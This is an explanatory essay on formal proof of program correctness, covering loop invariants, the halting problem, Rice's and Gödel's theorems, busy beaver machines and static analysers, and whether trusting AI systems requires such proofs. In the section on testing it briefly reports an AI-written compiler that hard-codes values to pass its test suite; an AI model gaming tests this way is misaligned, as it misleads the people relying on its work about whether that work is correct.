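# Formal proof of program correctness as a condition for trusting AI systems

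## What a proof of program correctness is

Formal verification means proving, by mathematical deduction, that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. Researchers have proved an operating system kernel and a C compiler correct in this sense, among other things, and some now argue that AI systems, or the software around them, need such proofs before anyone relies on them. Others reply that undecidability rules out such proofs in general, because no single algorithm can answer every question of this kind correctly, or that we trust people even though they cannot prove their own correctness. This debate raises the questions of whether trust in a program has to wait for a proof and what it would mean to have "proved" an AI system.

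A program is correct only relative to a specification. A program that returns 6 when given 3 is correct if it was meant to add up 1, 2 and 3, but incorrect if it was meant to square its input. The specifications that matter here describe semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how the programmer wrote it. "Returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n" is a semantic property because it holds for any program that computes that sum, whether the program adds the numbers one at a time or calculates n(n+1)/2. "Contains a loop" is not a semantic property, because it can be true of one of these programs and false of the other even though both compute the same thing.

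### A loop and its proof

Here is the program that adds the numbers one at a time.

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

The program's specification has two parts. The precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is that n is a whole number, zero or greater. The postcondition, which must hold once it stops, is that s = n(n+1)/2. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote this as P{Q}R, meaning that if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when Q finishes. The precondition matters even for this small program, because if n is −2, the loop never runs and s stays at 0, while the formula gives 1.

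The loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot follow every pass. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass leaves true. Here the invariant is s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n, which means that s is the sum of the first i positive integers and the counter i has not exceeded n.

Before the first pass, i and s are both 0. The invariant then reduces to 0 = 0·1/2, which is true by arithmetic, and 0 ≤ n, which is the precondition.

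If the invariant holds when a pass begins and i equals k at that point, then s = k(k+1)/2. Also, k < n, or the loop would have stopped. The line `i = i + 1` raises i to k+1, which is at most n because k and n are whole numbers. The line `s = s + i` then makes s equal to k(k+1)/2 + (k+1), which is (k+1)(k+2)/2, so the invariant holds again with k+1 in place of k.

The loop stops only when i < n is false, so at that point i ≥ n. The invariant guarantees i ≤ n, so i = n. Substituting n for i in s = i(i+1)/2 gives the postcondition.

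The proof so far does not show that the loop stops. It also needs a termination measure, a whole number that drops on every pass and cannot go below zero. Here n − i works, because each pass raises i by one, which lowers n − i by one, and i ≤ n keeps n − i from going negative. The measure starts at n, so the loop makes exactly n passes.

With n = 3 the run looks like this:

| Moment | i | s | i(i+1)/2 | n − i |
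|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After pass 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| After pass 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The columns for s and i(i+1)/2 agree on every line, and the program stops with s = 6, which is 3·4/2.

A machine can do most of this work. Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards, so whatever must be true of x after `x = f` must be true of f beforehand. For s = i(i+1)/2 to hold after `s = s + i`, the equation s + i = i(i+1)/2 must hold before it. Applying the rule again to the previous line, `i = i + 1`, gives s + i + 1 = (i+1)(i+2)/2, which simplifies to s = i(i+1)/2, the invariant at the top of the loop. These steps take only substitution and school algebra, but finding the invariant is harder.

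The method is about as old as the stored-program computer. Alan Turing presented it on 24 June 1949 at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. He compared checking a program to checking a long addition, where the checker can take each column separately if the column totals are written down. Turing proposed that the programmer likewise write down assertions about the states the machine can reach, together with a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. His example computed factorials by repeated addition. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* rewrites the example for Why3, a modern verification tool, and its proof needs the same elements as the proof of the loop above.

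Robert Floyd attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart in 1967, which Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, calls a rediscovery of the idea. Two years later, Hoare gave a set of rules that work directly on program text. His example program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, and he proved that when it stops, x = r + y·q with the remainder r smaller than y. He called this a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. It doesn't guarantee that the program stops. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, and the theorem is still true but useless, because it concerns only what holds when the program stops. Floyd's version of the same program had required y to be greater than 0 and used a decreasing quantity to show that the program stops.

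### What a thousand tests would establish

Suppose someone skips the proof, runs the loop on every n from 1 to 1,000, and finds that every answer matches the formula. This shows that the program is correct only for those thousand inputs. A program that stored those thousand answers in a table and returned zero for every other input would pass the same tests. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a similar case in real software, a C compiler written by AI agents in two weeks that hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

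John McCarthy, in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), likened debugging by example to verifying a mathematical theorem by substituting numbers. The best-known version of this complaint is in Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which says that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Dijkstra knew this was a little too strong as a general law. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the same essay allows for functions with finitely many inputs, where trying every input does prove correctness. But the number of inputs can quickly become too large to test. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

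Three tests can also complete the proof if we already know that the loop's output is a polynomial in n of degree at most two, because three points determine such a polynomial. But knowing this requires an argument about the code, which is already part of a proof.

The proof above and the thousand tests would both miss an overflow. The proof assumed that whole numbers have no upper limit, but many programs store them in a fixed number of bits. The largest number in the common signed 32-bit format is 2,147,483,647, and the sum exceeds it at n = 65,536. Hoare pointed out in 1969 that a machine might halt on overflow, stay at its largest value or wrap round to zero, and that a proof relying on one of these behaviours holds only on machines that have it. If the precondition for the summation loop is tightened to n ≤ 65,535, the proof also holds for 32-bit numbers.

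### Who checks the proof

People make mistakes in proofs as readily as in programs, so software usually checks the proofs. A verifier takes a program and a property and approves or rejects the program. It is sound if it never approves a program that violates the property, and complete if it approves every program that has the property. Meyer observes in *Soundness and Completeness* that either is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For most properties of interest, no tool can be both sound and complete on all programs. Meyer would rather give up some completeness, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed error, but he warns that programmers soon abandon a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

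A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), that checks proofs written by a person or an AI system. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a small example in the slides *Lean* (2026). The example defines "n is odd" to mean that some whole number k satisfies n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies k. Lean accepts 1 and rejects 2, because 2·2 + 1 is 5. The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks each proof step, and it must itself be correct. De Moura wants it to be a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit completely. Everything outside the kernel can be sophisticated or unreliable, since it can only propose proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) concludes that a language model does no damage by hallucinating a proof, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

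The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to show that a program is correct. It includes the kernel, the specification and the model of the machine, which is where the overflow error entered. *Trust*, a guide to what users of Lean rely on, distinguishes proofs about a program, which depend only on the kernel and its logic, from confidence in the running executable, which also depends on the compiler. The specification poses a particular difficulty because no checker can confirm that it is right. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement its author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* acknowledges.

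### Four targets for a proof about AI

The phrase "proving an AI system correct" covers four quite different undertakings.

One concerns the ordinary software around a model: the code that passes it requests, controls which files it may open and records what it does. None of this code is specific to AI, and the methods used for the summation loop apply, though they take much more work. De Moura reports that Amazon's cloud division has used Lean to verify Cedar, its engine for authorization policies (rules about who may do what).

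A proof can also concern the code a model writes. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, at any compression level, returns the original. De Moura stresses that Claude had no special training in theorem proving. The theorem is strong but narrower than "zlib is correct". A program that merely copied its input would satisfy it, because it doesn't require the output to be smaller. Someone still has to read the specification and ask what it leaves out, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026) treats this as the part of the job that remains for humans. As a shortcut for some programs, the user writes a slow version that is obviously right, and the AI writes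 a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. When de Moura tried this with a three-line function for processing trees, the AI produced seventy lines of optimised code and proof.

The network itself is harder to prove correct. In form it is a simple program, made of multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions, with millions or billions of numbers set by training. People can state and sometimes prove facts about it, for instance that no change to a given image below a certain size will alter the label the network assigns. Proving that the label is correct would require a postcondition that defines "this picture contains a pedestrian" as precisely as s = n(n+1)/2 defines s. Nobody has such a formula, and having one would make the network largely unnecessary.

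A proof about a system's effects on the world needs a mathematical model of the surroundings as well as of the program. To prove that an automatic brake keeps a car clear of pedestrians, engineers must write down how pedestrians move, how the camera behaves in rain and what the driver might do. The proof applies to the real world only as far as this model matches it. For "this assistant will do no harm", there is no agreed model and no agreed property to prove. *The Specification Spectrum* uses the term "specification inversion" for the problem that proving a system entirely correct first requires a flawless account of what it should do, which is hard to write for messy real-world systems. De Moura adds that a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor encodes values, so somebody has to decide what "correct" means.

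A proof about one target does not carry over to another. A verified permission checker will still let a model send a harmful email if the model has permission to send email.

### Necessary for what, and sufficient for what

People have relied on unproved programs for decades, and Hoare himself came to ask why this had gone so well. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) gives much of the credit to rigorous design review, targeted tests and the steady removal of errors from products already in wide use. In a passage that Regehr quotes, Hoare wrote that the problem of program correctness had proved "far less serious than predicted". This is good evidence that proof was not necessary for trusting the ordinary software of 1996. It is weaker evidence about systems whose failures would be too severe to learn from, because removing errors from products in use depends on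 users surviving those errors. De Moura has a different worry, that AI now produces code faster than anyone can review it.

Whether a proof of correctness is enough to trust a program is a separate question. In 1969 Hoare wrote that people could place "great reliance" on a program's results once the program, its compiler and the computer's hardware had all been proved correct, and then only as far as the electronics were reliable. He also assumed that someone could describe the user's intentions rigorously, which is reasonable for a division routine but is the main difficulty for most of what people want from an AI system.

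A similar confusion affects the parity argument, which holds that people cannot prove correctness in general either, so such proof is not a precondition for intelligence or safe use. The premise supports the conclusion about intelligence, because a person can solve hard problems without any proof about her own brain. Nor does a proof imply intelligence, since the summation loop has a complete proof and no intelligence. But safe use depends on how often a system errs, how much damage an error does, and whether anyone can step in. A very capable program without a proof can still be a bad choice for running a power station.

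## What the halting problem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem rule out

Somebody had to find the invariant and termination measure used in the proof for the summation loop. This search would be unnecessary if one program could reliably answer a yes-or-no question about any program. No program can do this for the question "does this program ever stop?" Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave the original argument for machines that print the digits of a number such as π. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method to decide which statements of first-order logic are provable, and Turing used his argument to show that none exists. Later authors recast his question as the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program stops on a given input or runs forever.

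### The diagonal program

Suppose someone claims to have written `halts(p, x)`, which always returns an answer: True if program p stops on input x, and False if p runs forever. The text of a program is data like any other, so p can take its own text as input. Anyone who has `halts` can then write this:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

`contrary` calls `halts` to check whether p stops when run on its own text, then does the opposite. It loops forever if the answer is True and stops if the answer is False.

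When `contrary` runs on its own text, either answer from `halts(contrary, contrary)` is wrong. If the answer is True, `contrary` loops forever, and if it is False, `contrary` stops. `halts` can avoid a wrong answer only by giving none, so nobody can write a version that always answers and is always correct.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the program stops or runs forever when given that text as input. The diagonal cells show what each program does with its own text. `contrary` does the opposite in each of these cases, so it differs from every row in at least one cell. But if `halts` existed, `contrary` would be a program with its own row, which is a contradiction.

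The argument assumes nothing about how `halts` works. It could be three lines long or a neural network with a trillion parameters.

### One algorithm for all programs, one proof for one program

The halting theorem states that every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt fails on some program. That program can differ from one algorithm to the next, and no single program defeats them all. Any given program either halts on a given input or doesn't, so either `return True` or `return False` is the correct algorithm for that case. Knowing which one is correct takes a proof, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a proof.

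One could also repair `halts` by adding a line that returns the right answer for `contrary`. The repaired version is a new algorithm, and it fails on the new `contrary` program built from it. Every algorithm for the halting problem fails on some program, though for any given program there is an algorithm that answers correctly.

Researchers have determined which programs stop for whole families of programs. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops, starting from a blank tape. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that the answer requires finding and discarding every machine that never stops, many of which fall into repeating loops. For five states the answer is 47,176,870 steps. FeedBagel's *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth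 Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870* reports that the proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and that the proof assistant Coq has checked it. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proof to Lean, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). The translation for two difficult machines, Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, took until 25 July.

One six-state machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. It stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly never stops, but nobody has proved this. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* compares the problem to the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about a similar rule (halve a number if it is even,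 triple it and add one if it is odd). Proving that Antihydra never stops is for now a hard problem in number theory, but the halting theorem doesn't rule out a proof.

### Rice's theorem

Whether a program stops is seldom what people most want to know about it. Suppose they want to know that it never deletes a file. Given any program p and input x, one can write a new program q:

```
def q(y):
    simulate(p, x)
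    delete("notes.txt")
```

The function `simulate` runs p on x inside an interpreter that discards p's output and gives p no access to real files, so q can delete a file only in its last line. The program q reaches that line and deletes the file if and only if p stops on x.

A checker that could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file would therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether p stops on x, one would write q and run the checker on it, without running p or q. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no such checker exists.

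Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in 1953. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof follows the same plan. It assumes that a program that loops forever and does nothing else lacks the property. (If that program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property, since deciding one decides the other.) Let g be any program that has the property, and let q simulate p on x and then behave exactly like g. Then q has the property if p stops, and lacks it if p runs forever, because in that case q does nothing. In the file example, the property is "deletes a file on some input", and g is a program that deletes one. The theorem applies once we count deletions as part of what a program computes.

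So no tool that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete on all programs for such a property. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a delete command. In a language where only that command deletes files, a checker that rejects every program containing it will never approve a program that deletes files. But it will also reject q when p runs forever, even though q is then harmless.

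*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs for a sufficiently general AI. This is correct for a verifier that has to handle every possible system, but it doesn't follow for one particular system. The same paper acknowledges that a fixed system can be verifiable at a given moment.

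### Why a violation is easier to establish than its absence

If a program deletes a file on some input, a tester can eventually discover this by running it on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. The tester eventually runs the program on every input for enough steps to reach any deletion. If the program never deletes a file, the test runs forever and the tester never learns that the program is safe.

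Even when a program does halt, running it may not be a practical way to find that out. In a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Busy Beaver Updates*, Shawn Ligocki discussed a six-state Turing machine that halts only after more steps than any simulator could run, a number too large to write out in full. Ligocki's proof that the machine halts uses a theorem from number theory.

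Finite runs can neither confirm nor refute some other requirements. "The program answers every request" is false if some request waits forever, but no finite run can show that, because the answer might come at the next step. A finite number of answered requests also cannot show that the program will answer them all. Computer scientists call such a requirement a liveness property, and reserve "safety property" for requirements such as "never deletes a file", whose violation happens at a definite step.

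A search for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much can depend on the missing half of the test. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. This program looks for an exception:

```
m = 3
while True:
    for all a, b, c from 1 to m and all n from 3 to m:
        if a**n + b**n == c**n:
            stop
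    m = m + 1
```

The program reaches every combination of a, b, c and n once m is large enough, so it stops if and only if the theorem is false. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his claim around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. For more than three centuries, nobody could have said whether these six lines would ever stop, and running them longer would not have settled the question. Wiles settled it with the theory of elliptic curves, which seems unrelated to loops.

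Many famous conjectures correspond to small programs in this way. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, announced that his student Adam Yedidia had built a 4,888-state Turing machine that stops only if the conjecture is false. By 2024, 27 states were enough, and Leng (2024), in *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, reported verifying a machine of that size in Lean.

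Yedidia also built a machine with 5,372 states that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, is false. We now know that it never stops, because Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers accepted it.

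### Safe programs with no proof of safety

Despite these successes, any fixed set of axioms leaves some programs that run forever without a proof that they do. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem.

Take a theory T, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Suppose that T is sound, meaning that everything it proves about programs is true, and mechanically listable, meaning that a computer can print its theorems one after another and eventually reach each of them. The usual theories of arithmetic and sets are listable, because a computer can generate every string of symbols in order of length and check which ones are valid proofs.

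Suppose T proved, for every program that runs forever, that it runs forever. We could then find out whether p stops on x by alternating between running p for one step and printing one theorem of T. If p stops, we will see it stop. If it runs forever, we will eventually print the theorem "p runs forever on x". Either way we get an answer, and it is right because T is sound. But this procedure would be the function `halts`, which cannot exist. So some program runs forever although T has no proof that it does.

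T also cannot prove that this program stops, because the program runs forever and T is sound. T can therefore prove neither that the program stops nor that it runs forever, which is an example of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. If we use this program as the p inside q, then q never deletes a file, but T cannot prove it. The link between q and p is simple enough for T to prove, so if T could prove that q is safe, it could also prove that p runs forever.

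If someone had shown that the axioms of set theory could neither prove nor refute Fermat's claim, the claim would have to be true, and the program searching for a counterexample would never halt. A counterexample would be four numbers that a finite calculation could check, and the axioms can prove the result of any finite calculation, so they would refute the claim if a counterexample existed.

The argument so far shows that an unprovable case exists but doesn't identify it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem identifies one by showing that a consistent theory of this kind, meaning one that proves no contradiction, cannot prove its own consistency. One proof uses a program g that searches T's proofs for a proof of "g runs forever" and stops if it finds one. (A standard programming trick lets a program refer to its own text.) If T proved that g runs forever, g would find the proof and stop.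 T would then also prove that g stops, because a finite run can be checked step by step, and so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, g runs forever and T cannot prove it.

We can carry out this reasoning within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, g runs forever". A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove that g runs forever, which we have just seen it cannot do. *Godel Second Incompleteness Theorem by Turing Machines*, on defuse.ca, also derives this theorem from Turing machines, assuming that an algorithm can check any proposed proof in T and always finishes.

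### Turing machines that set theory cannot settle

Gödel's second theorem suggests a way to build a program whose behavior a given theory cannot prove. The program lists the theory's proofs and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Researchers have built such a program for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), whose axioms are the standard foundation of mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. If ZF is also sound, it cannot prove that the program stops, either. Mathematicians usually add the axiom of choice, which turns ZF into ZFC, but this does not change which programs the theory can prove never stop.

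The interesting question is how small such a machine can be. The record, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists it, is 215 states. These are some of the steps towards it:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
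| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 2016 machine by Yedidia and Aaronson relied on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The three latest records come with proofs in Rocq. Part of the progress came from replacing ZF with simpler theories that are consistent exactly when ZF is. theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the theory inside the 230-state machine is "surprisingly 'small'" and appears to have just one axiom schema, a template that generates infinitely many axioms. theHigherGeometer also posted about a 192-state machine that followed in November 2026. It searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different theory, so it doesn't break the record for ZF.

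The smallest number of states at which ZF fails to determine the longest finite run could be far lower than 215. It is at least six, because the proof for five-state machines can be carried out in ZF. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asked whether set theory already fails at 20 states. After researchers found that six-state machines can run far longer than anyone had known, he wrote in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he "ought to adjust downwards" his guess about where the failure begins.

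Even if one theory cannot prove that a machine runs forever, a stronger theory may prove it easily. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) proved the consistency of ZF within Lean's type theory, with the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) as the only extra assumption. Together with the verified link between the 215-state machine and ZF, this proves that the machine never stops, for anyone who accepts Lean's logic. But Lean's logic is also listable, so if it is consistent, there is another machine whose endless run it cannot prove. Adding axioms moves this limit but does not remove it. When Matthew House strengthened ZFC with an axiom about very large infinite sets, he needed only 493 states to build a machine whose endless run the new theory cannot prove.

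All these machines were designed so that their behavior could not be proved. A file manager's safety is unlikely to depend on whether set theory is consistent. The incompleteness theorems guarantee that exceptions exist, but they give no reason to expect one in a program whose author has a sound argument for why it works.

### Why finite memory rarely helps

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have limited memory. A computer with b bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ᵇ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the computer stops by simulating it for that many steps. The same method can be used to decide whether the computer ever deletes a file. It also extends to computers that receive input, since an algorithm can list every state the computer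 can reach under any sequence of inputs.

The list of states is usually too long to check. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Even 270 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10⁸⁰. Checking every state works for small circuits and communication protocols, but for larger systems somebody has to find an argument that covers many states at once, as the invariant did for the summation loop. Gumbau Mezquita describes the verification of a fixed finite system as decidable but PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem.

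A proof about a computer with a fixed amount of memory, such as eight gigabytes, doesn't automatically cover one with sixteen. A claim about computers of every finite size again covers infinitely many cases. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide which statements of first-order logic hold in every finite structure.

The Fermat program, which would run forever in its ideal version, can stop on a finite machine. If the machine's 32-bit numbers wrap round to zero when they overflow, 2,048³ comes out as 0, because it equals 2³³. The test then accepts a = b = c = 2,048 and n = 3, since 0 + 0 = 0, and the program stops. Wiles's theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a program whose arithmetic wraps round.

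### Does every safe system have a proof of safety?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a formal proof exists for any safety property a system really has. He was replying to Dickson, who doubted in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical rules can capture the physical world well enough for such proofs. If Omohundro's claim were true in general, a missing proof would always mean either that the system is unsafe or that nobody has looked hard enough.

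In 1929, Gödel proved the completeness theorem, which states that a first-order statement can be proved from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every model of them. A model is any structure in which all the axioms are true. For example, axioms that describe items in a fixed order have among their models the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and also the integers, which extend below zero without end. "There is a first item" is true in the first model but false in the second, so it cannot be proved from the axioms.

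A safety claim can also be true but unprovable. "This program never deletes a file" means that no step numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on deletes one. But the axioms of arithmetic and set theory also have non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a model, a program can delete a file at one of these extra steps. No real computer would reach that step, because infinitely many ordinary steps come first. But anything the axioms prove must hold in all their models, so one model in which the program deletes a file is enough to rule out a proof.

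For the 215-state machine, the completeness theorem shows the opposite of what Omohundro needs. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever, so by the completeness theorem the machine stops in some model of ZF. On an ordinary tape, it still runs forever. If this machine replaces p inside q, then q never deletes a file, but ZF cannot prove that q is safe.

Second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets of numbers, can exclude the non-standard models. But as Gumbau Mezquita notes, it has no proof system that is both sound and complete, so the completeness theorem does not hold for it.

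Omohundro's claim does hold for bounded properties. If a program deletes no file in its first million steps on a given input, writing out those steps gives a proof. This works for all inputs at once, because a program can read at most a million symbols in a million steps, which leaves finitely many cases. It also works for unlimited runs on a fixed finite memory, where the proof can list every reachable state. These proofs need only ordinary calculation, not the completeness theorem, but some would be too long for anyone to write down. If the time limit grows with the length of the input, there are infinitely many cases again, and a proof is no longer guaranteed to exist.

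*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a more cautious version of the argument, that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find a vulnerability and exploit it. A missing proof doesn't logically imply a vulnerability, since no attacker, however capable, can make q delete a file if ZF is consistent. The claim is much more plausible as a prediction about complicated software that nobody designed with a proof in mind, but the evidence for it has to come from experience with software.

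Designers can also avoid many of the unprovable cases. Omohundro recommends giving a time limit and a safe fallback to programs that search for an answer of unpredictable difficulty. The Fermat program would then stop after, say, a million steps and report that it had found nothing. The step limit makes it easy to prove that this version stops, whereas settling whether the original stops took 358 years.

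## How verification tools work despite undecidability

By Rice's theorem, a verifier that always gives an answer must fail on some programs. Programmers still use verifiers because they have some choice about where the failures occur. They can limit the programs they write, accept false alarms, search only up to a bound, or find the proof another way and have the tool check it.

### Restricting the programs

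The halting problem arises because programs can run forever, which a total language prevents. Such a language has no `while` loops. It allows loops that fix their number of passes before they start, such as "for i from 1 to n", and functions that call themselves only on smaller inputs. The compiler checks the form of the program text, and every program it accepts stops on every input. Rocq's programming language is total. The summation loop is easy to write in a total language because it makes exactly n passes.

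But every total language excludes some programs that always stop, including its own interpreter. The interpreter `run(p, x)` takes a program p and an input x and returns the output of p on x. It always stops, because p does. Suppose someone wrote it in the language itself and then added this:

```
def d(p):
    return run(p, p) + 1
```

When d runs on its own text, `run(d, d)` returns whatever d returns, so d returns a number one larger than the number it returns. This is impossible, so nobody can write `run` in that language.

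The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, restricts programs in a similar way. Its eBPF feature lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the computer or expose its memory, so a verifier inspects each program's bytecode, and the kernel then loads or rejects the program. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and stops on all inputs.

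The Linux eBPF verifier follows the paths through a program and keeps a range of possible values for each register, a small storage cell in the processor. If a register holds a number from 5 to 15 and the program jumps when that number exceeds 10, the verifier narrows the range to 11–15 after the jump. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), which gives this example, also describes a class of bugs that stayed in the verifier for years. The verifier's arithmetic relies on the assumption that every range contains at least one possible value, which is false on a path that no run can take. Earlier soundness proofs relied on the same assumption.

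Developers have to change safe programs that the verifier rejects. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 such changes in popular eBPF projects. In 27 cases the developers split up a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits, and in 9 they worked around bugs in the verifier. The developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, had to split their code into seven programs.

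A program can pass the verifier and still be incorrect. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bugs that the verifier misses. One class reveals the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises to hinder attackers. With the help of Claude Opus 4.6, the Heimdall tool found and fixed nine bugs in real eBPF programs, and the programs' developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them.

### Accepting false alarms

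Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. An analyser based on it takes a program and the possible ranges of its inputs, and lists every place where an error might occur. An empty list proves that no error can occur. The trade-off is that some of the listed errors may be impossible.

The analyser works with an over-approximation, a deliberately enlarged set of possible behaviours that is easier to analyse and contains all the real ones. If nothing in the enlarged set causes an error, no real run can cause one. The simplest version keeps an interval for each variable. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 in this program:

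```
y = x - x
z = 1 / (y + 1)
```

When the analyser subtracts one interval from another, the lower bound is the smallest value of the first minus the largest of the second, and the upper bound is the largest of the first minus the smallest of the second. This gives [0 − 10, 10 − 0], so the analyser places y in [−10, 10] and y + 1 in [−9, 11]. The second interval contains 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because y is always 0 and the program divides by 1. It occurs because the intervals don't record that both occurrences of x stand for the same number. If the second line divided by y + 11 instead, the interval would be [1, 21] and the analyser would correctly approve the program, despite having the same imprecise estimate of y.

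The eBPF verifier makes the same mistake on real code. Cai and colleagues describe a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and the second takes up at most the remaining 800 − u, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier assigns the interval [0, 800] to both the second record's starting point and its length, adds them to get [0, 1600] for its end, and rejects the program.

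Loops need a further step, which the Cousots called widening. In the summation loop with n between 0 and 65,535, the counter i starts in [0, 0], and its interval grows to [0, 1] after one pass and [0, 2] after two. The analyser replaces the growing upper end with infinity instead of following every pass, then uses the loop condition to bring it back down. The body runs only when i < n, so i is at most 65,534 when a pass begins and at most 65,535 when it ends, which is the exact upper bound. No such condition limits s, so its upper end stays at infinity, and the analyser warns that s might overflow a 32-bit number. The invariant s = i(i+1)/2 rules out overflow, but an interval cannot express this relation between s and i.

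An analyser can avoid the false alarm about x − x by simplifying expressions first, and can avoid others by tracking relations between variables. Rice's theorem guarantees that some programs will still cause false alarms, but engineers can eliminate all of them for a particular family of programs.

The best-known example is Astrée, which analyses C programs in aircraft and other critical systems. It looks for run-time errors such as division by zero, overflow and reading past the end of an array. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. Analysing the program's 132,000 lines took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a PC. According to the same page, general-purpose analysers usually raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even at a rate of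 1%, someone would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

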